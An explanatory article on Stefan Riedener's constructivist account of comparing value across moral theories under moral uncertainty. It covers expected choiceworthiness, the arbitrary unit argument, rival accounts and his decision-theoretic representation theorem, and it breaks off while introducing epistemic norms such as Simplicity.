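# Riedener's constructivism about comparing value across moral theories

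## Why does weighing moral theories require a common scale?

An intertheoretic comparison is a statement that more is at stake according to one moral theory than according to another. Such comparisons matter to anyone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to take several into account before acting. Many philosophers think these comparisons are meaningless. Constructivism about intertheoretic comparisons is the view that some of them are true, and that good reasoning about one's own uncertainty makes them true, rather than a fact about value that holds independently of that reasoning. The philosopher Stefan Riedener proposed the view in 2019 and developed it in *Uncertain Values* (2021).

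### The missing exchange rate

In Riedener's main example, someone can either create a massive population of happy people (option *a*) or slightly benefit one person who already exists (option *b*). On total utilitarianism (TU), only the sum of wellbeing matters, so *a* is far better. On a person-affecting deontological theory (PAD), there is reason to benefit people who exist but no comparable reason to create new ones, so *b* is better.

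Suppose the person choosing knows every ordinary fact about the two options but not which moral theory is true. This is moral uncertainty. Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend, as their default, the popular proposal to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). On this proposal, she multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

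Let her credence be 0.4 in TU and 0.6 in PAD. On TU, *a* beats *b* by 10 units. On PAD, *b* beats *a* by 1 unit. It is tempting to set 0.4 × 10 against 0.6 × 1 and declare *a* the winner. But the 10 counts TU units and the 1 counts PAD units, and nothing so far guarantees that these are the same size. Write *k* for the number of TU units that one PAD unit is worth. The expected advantage of *a* over *b*, in TU units, is then

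0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × *k* = 4 − 0.6*k*

This is positive only if *k* is below about 6.67. If *k* is 1, *a* wins by 3.4, and if *k* is 10, *b* wins by 2. The exchange rate can easily matter more than the credences. If *k* were 100, she would need a credence of about 0.91 in TU for *a* to win.

Neither theory fixes *k*. The numbers attached to a theory record which options are better than which, and how the differences between them compare within that theory. Multiply every PAD score by a hundred and all of this stays the same, just as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the proportions between temperature differences alone. (Adding a constant to every PAD score does no harm, because it raises the expected score of both options equally. Only the size of the unit matters.)

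MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and attribute it to Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), which concludes that comparisons across theories are meaningless. The argument relies on the idea that gambles give meaning to claims about how much better one option is than another. If *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, the gap between *A* and *B* equals the gap between *B* and *C* when *B* for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of *A* or *C*. This test can compare gaps within TU or within PAD, but it can't compare a gap in TU with a gap in PAD.

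### The sceptics and My Favourite Theory

Edward Gracely raised the problem in 1996 for two theories much like TU and PAD. He asked whether a small loss according to a person-affecting utilitarianism matters more or less than a large loss, of lives never created, according to total utilitarianism. He saw no way to answer. Riedener quotes his reason, that there is "no abstract scale of 'wrongness' outside of the rank provided within a ...".

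John Broome's version of the problem concerns total and average utilitarianism. The unit of value is wellbeing for total utilitarianism and wellbeing per person for average utilitarianism, and Broome thinks averaging the two makes no more sense than averaging a distance and a speed. Brian Hedden worked out what happens if we treat one unit of each as equal. MEC then favours a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness, unless one's credence in average utilitarianism exceeds 99.9999999916%. Hedden considers this crazy. MacAskill and colleagues are less troubled when one theory swamps the calculation, because ordinary empirical hypotheses can do the same. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have swamped any calculation of expected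 value, but nobody would infer that the end of the planet would have been less bad than it seems. Their reply removes one reason for scepticism, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate between the two units.

James Hudson's 1989 argument is harder to answer. Tarsney reproduces it, with its numbers, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. An agent has credence 0.6 that pleasure is the only good and 0.4 that self-realization is. One act yields ten units of pleasure ("hedons") and two units of self-realization ("reals"); another yields nine hedons and thirty reals. If a real is worth more than about a nineteenth of a hedon, the second act has the higher expected value. But Hudson points out that the agent is *certain* there is no such exchange rate, because she knows that one of the two goods is worthless, though not which one.

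A sceptic still has to choose something, and several sceptics settle on My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on whichever theory has the highest credence. In the example that theory is PAD, so a sceptic who follows the rule chooses *b*, and would still choose it if the happy population were a billion times larger. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. If PAD is split into two slightly different versions with a credence of 0.3 each, TU, at 0.4, becomes the favourite. Riedener calls the move from scepticism to this rule ad hoc. Probabilities and values ordinarily both determine how good a gamble is, and if the values are incomparable, that is no reason to use the probabilities alone.

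Another possible response, which Aboodi discusses, is Carr's claim that one can maximize expected value under this kind of uncertainty without comparing value across theories. Most defenders of MEC have instead tried to show that the comparisons exist.

### Meaning, truth and grounds

Riedener divides the sceptical challenge into three questions about claims such as "one PAD unit is worth five TU units". The question of meaning is what it would be for such a claim to be true. The question of truth is whether the claim is true, or whether the right number is fifty, or whether there is no right number. The question of grounds is what makes the true comparisons true, given that a moral theory normally includes nothing about how valuable things would be if another theory were correct.

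An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. Someone could understand what it would take for a glass of fine wine, on a theory where only wellbeing has value, to matter as much as a Paul Klee sketch does on a theory where only beauty has value, and still not know whether it does. Riedener answers the question of meaning by appealing to what one ought to do when uncertain, and the question of grounds by appealing to norms of reasonable belief. A subjectivist would answer the question of grounds by appealing to the person's own attitudes. Riedener reaches both answers after rejecting rival accounts, which are about moral theories in general, though his book is mainly about axiologies, theories of which outcomes are better than which.

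One case serves as a test for all of them. Tarsney imagines an agent, Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does too. She has credence *p* in a pleasure-only theory and 1 − *p* in a pleasure-and-beauty theory. Call the amount of beauty that equals one hedon in value, on the second theory, an aestheton. Both theories count an option's hedons and only one counts its aesthetons, so the expected value of an option is

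hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons

With *p* at 0.7, an option with eight hedons and ten aesthetons scores 11 and beats an option with ten hedons and no beauty. This looks like a sensible way for Clara to reason, but it assumes that a hedon is worth the same on both theories. A good account of comparisons should either justify that assumption or explain why it is wrong.

### Equal stakes on every theory

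Structural accounts derive the exchange rate only from the shape of each theory's ranking. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that in every choice the gap between the best and the worst option should count as equally large on all theories. In the TU and PAD case this makes *k* equal to 10, so the rule selects *b*. Whenever two theories conflict over just two options, Lockhart's rule favours the theory with more credence, as does My Favourite Theory. The two rules can differ only when there are more theories or more options. William MacAskill instead proposes equalising the theories' variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

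Structural accounts are appealing because they use only what the arbitrary unit argument doesn't undermine, and because they prevent swamping. Lockhart compared his principle to counting votes equally, however strong the voters' preferences. Riedener adds that structural accounts make few metaphysical commitments, since they need principles of rationality but no further facts about value. Lockhart's version has the particular defect that it can rank an option as best even when an available alternative is better on every theory under consideration. But Riedener's main complaint is that all structural accounts ignore what the theories are about, while our intuitions about comparisons depend on it.

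MacAskill and colleagues give an example structured like Clara's. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. There are three options.

| Option | Humans only | All creatures, natural scale | All creatures, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

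The two theories differ only over animals, yet equalizing their ranges cuts the value of the same hundred humans to a fifth. Equalizing their variance over these three options has nearly the same effect, leaving that value at about 22. Clara would likewise have to conclude that pleasure matters less if beauty matters too. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a man, Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing in the value of art, then in reasons to help others, then in the value of his own happiness. It seems he could reasonably think that less and less is at stake. On a structural account, each value he gives up makes the remaining ones count for more, until he gives up the last one and everything drops to zero at once.

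So the best-known advocates of equal variance reject it as an account of how theories compare. They use it as a voting rule to give each theory an equal say when the theories can't be compared, and rely on other grounds when they can. Riedener objects to this combination too, asking why we should cover up real incomparability with a convenient normalisation. His objection may not succeed, since MacAskill and colleagues can answer that people adopt different rules for different states of information all the time, and that someone with no exchange rate still has to act. But this answer only defends a decision rule and doesn't tell us what *k* is.

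### Shared content

Tarsney starts from what theories have in common. If Clara's two theories agree about everything to do with pleasure, then pleasure can serve as the common unit. Theories with no overlap can sometimes be linked through a third. For example, a pleasure-only theory and a knowledge-only theory become comparable for someone who also has some credence in a theory on which pleasure and knowledge are both good, as long as the exchange rates are consistent.

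Riedener classes Tarsney's account as metaphysical. He reads Tarsney as positing facts about value itself that hold regardless of anyone's uncertainty, such as the fact that pleasure has the same value whether or not beauty is valuable. Riedener has two worries about such facts. First, it is unclear what they mean, especially when they involve numbers. For example, it is unclear what it would be for pleasure to be worth exactly half as much if beauty were valuable. Second, it would be strange for the world to contain such facts. If pleasure is in fact the only good, it is hard to see why there should also be a fact about how its value compares with values implied by a false theory.

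Tarsney argues that we already accept facts of this sort. Suppose pleasure is the only good, and pressing a button will either save five people or kill ten. Anyone who decides by expected value assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same whether the button saves or kills. This seems true, and Tarsney sees no reason why whatever makes it true should not extend to the case of beauty. Riedener replies that an ordinary fact explains the button case. If the value of a pleasure necessarily depends only on its intensity and duration, then pleasure has the same value in every possible world, whatever the button does there. But nothing follows from this about how valuable pleasure would be if beauty also had value.

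In a harder case from Tarsney, a child must decide whether to divert a trolley away from 65 people and into a marching band nine wide and eight deep. He can't remember whether 9 × 8 is 63 or 72. Giving each answer even odds, he expects 67.5 deaths if he diverts the trolley, and rightly leaves it alone. His reasoning assumes that a life is worth the same on either answer, although there is no possible world in which 9 × 8 is 63. So an explanation in terms of possible worlds can't be complete. The case doesn't settle whether the missing part would also cover beauty.

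In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney claims less about what grounds comparisons than Riedener's label suggests. He writes that the exchange rates inside the theories Clara finds plausible ground her comparisons. Even if those theories are false, her credence in them, together with true principles of rationality, is enough to make her hedging rational. This view is fairly close to Riedener's own, but it leaves unsupported the assumption that a hedon has the same value across theories, which is simply a stipulation in Clara's case.

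MacAskill and colleagues address this point by imagining an agent with credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure. If every unit keeps its value across theories, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney holds that such an agent is irrational without some further belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that anyone needs such beliefs.

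The method can give useful answers even where the shared content doesn't fix an exact rate of comparison. One of Tarsney's agents, Simone, is torn between utilitarianism and a theory on which the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing count double. The second theory could be raising the importance of the badly off or lowering that of everyone else. If nothing in the theory settles which, Tarsney suggests that the interests of the badly off are worth between one and two times as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism. If Simone has equal credence in the two theories and must choose between giving five units of wellbeing to a person above the threshold and four to a person below it, helping the worse-off person is the better choice at every rate in that range. If she can give that person only 3.5 units, the better choice depends on the rate.

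Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories "may turn out to be few, small, and far between". A person-affecting utilitarianism would share with TU a concern for people who already exist, which would suggest a value for *k*, but PAD is deontological, and it is much less clear what it shares with TU. Riedener asks us to imagine a fact that breaking a certain promise would be as bad on a deontological theory as 25 hangnails are on a pleasure theory. Where no comparison is available, Tarsney tentatively suggests weighing theories within each comparable group and then making a best guess between groups. This makes the splitting problem for My Favourite Theory less severe, since groups are coarser than theories, but Riedener finds the proposal as ad hoc as My Favourite Theory itself.

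### Keyed up and calmed down

A theory might also come with its own absolute scale. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, needed to compare value across theories because he argued that whether to accept a theory as a basis for action depends on its probability and its "disparity", the gap between the value of its best option and the average value of the others. In a passage that Riedener quotes, Ross holds that two theories can differ over how much disappointment an outcome warrants. Riedener spells this out with two versions of the pleasure theory that rank every option and every gamble identically. On the keyed up version, one ought to be extremely disappointed at having caused someone a hangnail, while on the calmed down version, mild disenchantment is the fitting response to having caused mass torture. The theories themselves then provide an exchange rate, because more is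 at stake where stronger attitudes are fitting.

This absolutist account is attractive because it requires no facts beyond those already in the theories. But it does require that being better is a matter of which attitudes are fitting, and that idea has well-known difficulties. If a millionaire offers you £100 to be pleased about a cup of mud, you have a reason to be pleased, but the mud isn't any better. Riedener's more specific objection is that there are no facts about how strong our attitudes should be in absolute terms. Two people might rank everything alike, and their disappointments might always stand in the same proportions, but one of them might feel everything more intensely. The absolutist account implies that at least one of them is wrong about the value of everything, whereas Riedener thinks one is simply more emotional than the other.

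MacAskill and colleagues make the best case for the other side. Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters, but that the welfare of her family and friends matters more, say five times as much as a stranger's. She then becomes an impartial utilitarian. She could do this by deciding that personal relationships add no value, so that everyone counts for 1, or by deciding that she stands in the morally important relationship to all of humanity, so that everyone counts for 5. The resulting theories rank all options in the same way, but for different reasons, and they make different reactions fitting. In the first case, it is fitting for her to feel disappointed at what her friends have lost, and in the second, to feel a new connection with strangers. If she had a credence of 0.2 in one of these theories and 0.8 in a non-consequentialist theory, utilitarian considerations would win more often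 under MEC if the utilitarian theory were the one on which everyone counts for 5.

Sophie's story makes it believable that two theories can agree on every ranking and still differ in how much is at stake, but it is weaker support for an absolute scale. We can tell her two theories apart because we measure both against her earlier view, in which strangers counted for 1 and friends for 5. Riedener's two people share no earlier view, so it is hard to say what the calmer person is missing.

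## What does it mean to say that more is at stake on one theory than on another?

The arbitrary unit argument considers only gambles in which the moral theory stays fixed. But for anyone who is unsure whether TU or PAD is true, every choice is also a gamble on which theory is true. Creating the happy population is much better than not creating it if TU is true, and slightly worse if PAD is true. Ross suggested in passing in 2006 that we could infer a comparison between the theories from a judgement about which choice is most rational in a case like this.

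Riedener takes the exchange rate between two theories to consist in facts about what someone uncertain between them ought to do, so working backwards from those facts is not just a way of estimating a rate that holds anyway. On this ought-first approach, more is at stake on TU than on PAD exactly when someone with equal credence in the two theories ought to do what TU recommends.

To get a number, we vary the credences until the options tie. Suppose T1 favours one option and T2 the other, and someone with credence 0.2 in T1 and 0.8 in T2 ought to be indifferent between them. If she ought to maximize expected choiceworthiness, then

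0.2 × (difference on T1) = 0.8 × (difference on T2)

so the difference on T1 is four times the difference on T2. In the main example, a tie at a credence of one third in TU would make a PAD unit worth 5 TU units, and a tie at one half would make it worth 10.

This calculation assumes MEC, which many people reject. It also requires different choices to yield the same rate. If the choice between *a* and *b* made a PAD unit worth 5 TU units and some other choice made it worth 50, there would be no exchange rate. In his book, Riedener tries to establish both points with a theorem.

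### Goodness in light of uncertainty

The theorem is about axiologies. TU can be stated as one, but PAD can't, at least not straightforwardly, because it concerns what we have reason to do and not only which outcomes are better. In one of Riedener's examples, Raphael has a pill that can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He is unsure between a speciesist axiology, on which it is better to help Martha, and a non-speciesist one, on which it is better to help Baldwin. Even if the speciesist axiology is true, we can still ask which option is better in light of Raphael's uncertainty, and the answer might be to help Baldwin. Riedener calls goodness in this sense m-value, short for "meta-value". It takes into account both ordinary uncertainty and uncertainty about axiologies. Expected Value Maximisation (EVM), the counterpart of MEC for axiologies,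 is the view that one option is m-better than another exactly when it has a higher average value across the axiologies, weighted by their probabilities.

The formal setting has a finite set of outcomes and a finite list of axiologies, T1 to Tn. Each axiology ranks ordinary prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The m-value relation ranks richer prospects, which assign a probability to every pair of an axiology and an outcome. For a richer prospect *f*, *f*(*i*, *x*) is the probability that T*i* is true and outcome *x* occurs. If T2 and T3 are equally likely, and on either theory there is a 1/2 chance that a person suffers and a 1/2 chance that a donkey suffers instead, each of the four pairs has probability 1/4.

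Some of these prospects are odd. In one, a donkey benefits if one axiology is true and a person benefits if another is. No natural act has this effect, but Riedener imagines a button that would, built by a trustworthy demon who knows the true axiology. The m-value relation also ranks prospects that differ in how likely each axiology is, although nobody can choose between such prospects. Leonard Savage's classic version of decision theory is similarly odd, because it requires preferences about a hike that is rain-swept even if the sun shines. Riedener's prospects are at least conceivable, but it is a strong assumption that there is a fact about how every pair of them compares.

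### The axioms and the theorem

Riedener adopts four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in decision theory. Below, *f* ≿ *g* means that *f* is at least as m-good as *g*, and *f* ≻ *g* means that it is m-better. The mixture *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h* leads to *f* with probability *p* and to *h* otherwise. Both *p* and *q* lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
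|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *f* is at least as m-good as *g*, and *g* as *h*, then *f* is at least as m-good as *h*. | If *f* ≿ *g* and *g* ≿ *h*, then *f* ≿ *h* |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as m-good as the other. | *f* ≿ *g* or *g* ≿ *f* |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, preserves their order. | If *f* ≻ *g*, then *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h* ≻ *pg* + (1 − *p*)*h* |
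| Continuity | If *g* lies between *f* and *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is m-better than *g*, and some mixture is m-worse. | If *f* ≻ *g* and *g* ≻ *h*, then for some *p* and *q*, *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h* ≻ *g* and *g* ≻ *qf* + (1 − *q*)*h* |

If the m-value relation satisfies these axioms, we can assign a number, or utility, to each pair of an axiology and an outcome, so that one prospect is at least as m-good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. But these utilities might bear no sensible relation to the axiologies, because a ranking that reversed every axiology's own ranking could satisfy all four axioms.

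Riedener therefore adds two requirements. Each axiology must satisfy the same four axioms in its own ranking of ordinary prospects. And m-value must satisfy a Pareto Condition, which applies to any two prospects that give the axiologies the same probabilities. If the prospects are equally good on every axiology with a nonzero probability, they are equally m-good. If *f* is at least as good as *g* on all of these axiologies and better on at least one, *f* is m-better. In symbols, let *f*ᵢ be the ordinary prospect that *f* amounts to if T*i* is true, so that *f*ᵢ(*x*) is *f*(*i*, *x*) divided by the total probability of T*i*. If *f*ᵢ ∼ᵢ *g*ᵢ for every such *i*, then *f* ∼ *g*. If *f*ᵢ ≿ᵢ *g*ᵢ for every such *i*, and *f*ⱼ ≻ⱼ *g*ⱼ for some *j* among them, then *f* ≻ *g*. (The subscripts on the relations mark each axiology's own ranking, and ∼ means "equally good".)

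Given all of these conditions, the Basic Representation Theorem establishes that there is a utility function *u* such that

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if Σ *f*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*) ≥ Σ *g*(*i*, *x*)*u*(*i*, *x*)

where the sums run over all pairs of an axiology and an outcome. For each axiology T*i*, the utilities *u*(*i*, *x*) also represent that axiology's own ranking of ordinary prospects. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that the only other functions that do the same job are those of the form *su* + *t*, with *s* positive.

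This uniqueness deals with the problem of the arbitrary unit. Because the utilities have to represent m-value as well as each axiology, we can't rescale one axiology alone and can only multiply all the utilities by a common factor. Riedener agrees with Nissan-Rozen that a single theory's ranking can't settle the exchange rate, but thinks other facts can, such as facts about how a theory weighs against others under uncertainty.

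The argument parallels the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi assumed, roughly, that each individual's preferences and society's preferences satisfy a set of decision-theoretic axioms, and that society's preferences also satisfy something like a Pareto condition. It follows that some utility function for society is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If utility represents welfare and everyone's welfare has equal weight, the result is utilitarianism, and we can infer comparisons of welfare between people from society's preferences. Riedener replaces people with axiologies and social preference with m-value.

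### From utilities to values

So far the utilities are only mathematical and might not measure anything. Riedener connects them to value with two definitions, which he calls the prospect-explications. Within an axiology, one difference in value is *n* times another exactly when the corresponding difference in utility is *n* times the other. The same holds across axiologies, provided that the utilities come from a function that represents both the m-value relation and each axiology, and is unique in the way described above. The function also fixes how levels of value compare, though a real choice depends only on the differences.

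With these definitions in place, the Basic Representation Theorem becomes the Expected Value Theorem. Under the same conditions,

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if Σ *f*(*i*, *x*)*G*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ Σ *g*(*i*, *x*)*G*ᵢ(*x*)

where *G*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of *x* on T*i*. This is EVM. The book's basic version takes the probabilities of the axiologies as given. Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) derives them along with the values, with the help of an additional consistency axiom.

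Riedener offers the definitions as useful stipulations, since he thinks there is no ordinary meaning to discover. If someone claims that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, we don't understand the number until she explains it. She might mean that saving ten people with lives like Edward's would be as good as saving thirty-seven with lives like Charlotte's. The prospect-explication instead explains such numbers in terms of gambles. Suppose someone thinks that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected square root of value. For her, raising one half of an even gamble from 1 to 4 does as much good as raising the other half from 0 to 1, although she calls the first improvement three times as large. On Riedener's definition, improvements that count equally in a gamble are equal, so her view can't be stated in those terms.

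Within one axiology, we could instead define two differences in value at different times as equal if they contribute equally to the goodness of history as a whole. To extend this definition across axiologies, we would have to imagine histories in which one axiology is true for a century and another is true for the next, and it is doubtful that there are facts about which of these histories are better. Treating "this gap is larger than that one" as a basic judgement that needs no definition doesn't help much either. Such judgements do fix a scale within an axiology if the set of outcomes is rich enough, but Riedener doubts that we understand them apart from contexts such as gambles. Suppose someone says that money has the same value to her however much she has, yet always prefers a certain sum to an even chance of double or nothing. She would have to explain what she means by "the same value".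 Across axiologies, he thinks, we have no direct grasp of such judgements.

### What the axioms exclude

My Favourite Theory, which many sceptics adopt, violates the Pareto Condition. Suppose T1 has probability 0.6 and T2 has probability 0.4, and two prospects are equally good on T1 but one is better on T2. My Favourite Theory ranks them equally, even though neither theory gives a reason against the one that is better on T2.

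An obvious repair is to let the less probable theory break ties, but a case in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* shows that the repaired view violates Continuity. T1 has probability 2/3 and T2 has 1/3. On T1, *f* and *g* are equally good and *h* is worse. On T2, *f* is best, and *g* and *h* are equally good. The repaired view ranks *f* above *g*, because T2 breaks the tie, and *g* above *h*, because *g* is better on T1. By Continuity, some mixture of *f* and *h* should then be m-better than *g*. But any mixture with some chance of *h*, however small, is worse than *g* on T1, so the repaired view ranks it below *g*. A defender who gave up Continuity instead would have to accept that the slightest loss on the favourite theory outweighs any gain on the other.

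Risk aversion across axiologies conflicts with Independence. One risk-averse rule calculates an option's expected value on each axiology, takes the square root of each value, and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each axiology. This rule penalises options that do very badly on one axiology. Suppose T1 and T2 each have probability 0.5. Outcome *x* is worth 0 on T1 and 31 on T2, and outcome *y* is worth 30 on T1 and 0 on T2.

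| Prospect | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* for certain | 0 | 31 | 2.78 |
| *y* for certain | 30 | 0 | 2.74 |
| Even chance of *x* or *y* | 15 | 15.5 | 3.90 |

The rule ranks *x* above *y*, so by Independence *x* for certain (an even chance of *x* or *x*) should be m-better than an even chance of *x* or *y*. But the rule ranks *x* far below that mixture. A risk-averse person may reply that the mixture is better because it has a decent expected value whichever theory is true. Riedener concedes that examples like this can cast doubt on Independence as well as on risk aversion. But he finds the idea behind the axiom compelling, which is that replacing part of a gamble with something better improves the gamble if everything else stays the same.

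A rule that takes the square root of each outcome's value before averaging would keep Independence, but it violates the Pareto Condition even for someone who is certain of T1. Suppose she can choose between an outcome worth 20 and an even chance of 10 or 31. The gamble is better on T1, with an expected value of 20.5, but the rule ranks the certain 20 higher, by about 4.47 to 4.37. This ranking is hard to justify by appeal to uncertainty between theories, since she has none.

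The Pareto Condition is more controversial for people than for theories. In Riedener's version of a 2013 argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, Antonio and Leonore can either receive 20 units of good each or face a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The lottery is a better prospect for both, since each can expect 20.5 units on average. But it is certain to end in inequality, so an egalitarian may prefer the equal outcome. Riedener sees no comparable reason to want an option to be equally good on every axiology, because axiologies are not people and suffer no injustice if an option is bad according to them.

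The axioms also restrict which axiologies the theorem covers. An axiology violates Continuity if it assigns infinite value to some outcomes and finite value to others, or if it puts any gain in wellbeing above every gain in beauty. Riedener thinks we should have some credence in axiologies that violate the axioms. Someone certain of such an axiology should rank her options as it does, so the m-value relation would violate the axioms too. He therefore limits the theorem to uncertainty among axiologies that satisfy the axioms, and considers this range wide enough to be interesting.

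### Does the definition presuppose EVM?

In 2009 Andrew Sepielli raised what seems to be a charge of circularity. If intertheoretic comparisons are by definition whatever makes expected value come out right, then EVM is, in his words, "merely assumed as a means to solving the problem". Riedener replies that the axioms do nearly all of the work. Once they hold, each axiology's utilities must be a rescaled version of its values. Ignoring constants, the m-value of a prospect is then a sum of terms of the form

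probability of T*i* × *s*ᵢ × expected value on T*i*

with a fixed positive weight *s*ᵢ for each axiology. My Favourite Theory and risk aversion are already out of the running. The only remaining rivals to EVM are views that give some axiologies a greater weight than others, over and above their probabilities and values. The definition excludes these views and no others.

This answers the charge that the whole argument is circular, but the last step is harmless only if we have no other way to measure how large the values are. Ross's absolutist account provides one, because the strength of the fitting attitudes sets the scale. Someone who accepts that account can ask whether all axiologies should have equal weight, and a definition doesn't settle that question. Riedener's reply to Sepielli therefore depends on his case against absolute scales.

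### Which explains which?

William MacAskill objected in 2014 that accounts of this kind get the order of explanation wrong. It seems natural to say that someone torn between TU and PAD ought to follow TU *because* more is at stake on it. The ought-first approach appears to imply the reverse, that more is at stake on TU because she ought to follow it.

Riedener denies that he reverses the order of explanation. On his view, the comparison and the m-value fact are the same fact, so neither explains the other. He illustrates this with a single axiology on which natural beauty and wellbeing both have value. Suppose a prospect with a 0.4 chance of destroying some natural beauty and a 0.6 chance of benefiting Antonio is exactly as good as the status quo. By definition, the benefit is then worth two thirds as much as the beauty. There may still be a deeper explanation of why the prospect and the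 status quo are equally good. Perhaps God would be indifferent between them, or perhaps the best systematisation of our intuitions implies that they are equally good. But the ratio of two thirds can't explain why they are equally good, because it is the same fact described differently.

Riedener adds that the objection requires an independent understanding of the ratio, which he doesn't think anyone has. Defining the ratio in terms of time wouldn't help the objector, because that would also identify it with a fact about what is better than what. This seems right, but it means that "because more is at stake on TU" no longer gives someone a reason to follow TU. It only restates the advice, so the reason has to come from somewhere else.

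The theorem doesn't supply that reason, because it applies only if there are m-value facts that satisfy the axioms. A sceptic can accept the definition of a comparison and deny that any comparison holds. On the sceptic's view, one option is at least as m-good as another only if it is at least as good on every axiology with a nonzero probability. When two such axiologies disagree about a pair of options, neither option is at least as m-good as the other. Completeness then fails, and there are no ties from which to derive an exchange rate. Riedener doubts that m-value is complete, and later weakens the axiom. Even if the m-value facts satisfy every axiom, the theorem doesn't determine what they are. In Raphael's case, the axioms allow either helping Baldwin or helping Martha to be m-better.

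## What makes a comparison true, if it is not discovered?

Suppose it is 99% likely that the welfare of all animals matters and 1% likely that only human welfare does. In one prospect, a million non-human mammals live long and happy lives, and one person has a hangnail. In another, the mammals live long lives full of torture, and the person has no hangnail. The human-only axiology ranks the second prospect higher, so a sceptic who recognises a ranking only where all the axiologies agree must say that neither prospect is m-better. Riedener finds this very hard to believe. He has the same reaction when the axiologies have less in common, for example when the pleasure theory is 99% likely and favours happy lives for a million people, while the beauty theory is 1% likely and favours saving a Klee sketch.

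These cases support the first premise of his book's Minimal Argument, which is that one option can be at least as m-good as another even though an axiology with nonzero probability ranks it lower. The second premise is that some intertheoretic comparisons hold if this ever happens and m-value satisfies the Pareto Condition and all the decision-theoretic axioms except perhaps Completeness. Without Completeness, it may take a set of utility functions to represent the m-value facts, and a comparison is true if it holds on every function in the set.

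Riedener also points out that nearly every decision involves some axiological uncertainty, so a ranking that required unanimity would rarely be enough for us to decide what to do. He draws a parallel with comparisons of wellbeing between people. Philosophers dispute what these comparisons mean, but everyone says that a healthy person is better off than a sick one, and a theory that rules this out probably contains a mistake.

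If EVM is correct, the case of the mammals shows only that the hangnail matters less than 99 times as much on the human-only axiology as the whole difference between the prospects matters on the other axiology. My Favourite Theory also gives the intuitive answer here, because it follows the axiology that has a probability of 99%. Defenders of that theory can accept the first premise and reject the second, so the argument against them is only as strong as the axioms.

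### Brute facts and personal preferences

Even if some comparisons hold, Riedener doubts that they are brute facts, with nothing deeper to explain them. He accepts that some normative facts may be brute, such as that pain is bad or that we are all morally equal. But facts about how to rank gambles over several moral theories seem to him too complex to be brute.

Subjectivists think the comparisons are up to the person who makes them. Riedener reads Amelia Hicks this way. In Hicks's view, decision-makers assign their own utilities to the possible outcomes, and these utilities, rather than the moral theories' evaluations, determine which action has the highest expected utility for them. This resembles the Humean view that any consistent preferences are rational.

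Riedener objects that subjectivism lets someone decide on a whim that pleasure would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty also had value. With equal credence in the two theories, she would be indifferent between securing one pleasure if beauty has value and securing 113.27 such pleasures if it doesn't. Similarly, a man might have a little credence in the Nietzschean view that he is an Übermensch, for whom it is best to do as he pleases, and inflate the stakes of that view until it always outweighs his other views. A subjectivist couldn't criticise either of them. Subjectivism also gives no guidance to people without such preferences. Riedener adds that a belief must be capable of being wrong, so if there is no standard of correctness, these people don't have beliefs about how theories compare.

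A more recent subjectivist proposal avoids this last objection because it relies on desires, which don't need a standard of correctness. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaces the value an option has on a theory with how strongly the agent desires the option on the supposition that the theory is true. In one example, a lottery winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory that assigns 1,000 to a malaria charity and 10 to helping relatives, and 0.6 in a family-centred theory that assigns them 40 and 60. MEC favours the charity, which has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for helping relatives. But if the winner wouldn't care very much about impartial morality even if it were correct, Makins's rule can favour helping relatives.

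Makins grants that this may seem too permissive, but replies that instrumental rationality concerns only how well people pursue the aims they have. Someone with bad aims may be open to moral criticism without being irrational in this sense. That is a fair defence of a theory of instrumental rationality, but it doesn't help the lottery winner who asks how much each theory *should* influence her.

### Simplicity, Conservatism and Coherence

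Riedener looks to epistemic norms for the missing standard. These are rules for reasonable belief that we have reason to accept whether or not we care about comparing moral theories. He gives three examples and says that others may matter more. Clara's case shows how these norms work. She is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does.

According to Simplicity, one should prefer simpler sets of credences to more complex ones, other things equal. It is simpler for Clara to suppose that pleasure has the same value on both of her theories than that its values differ by a factor of 113.27, or by any other factor.

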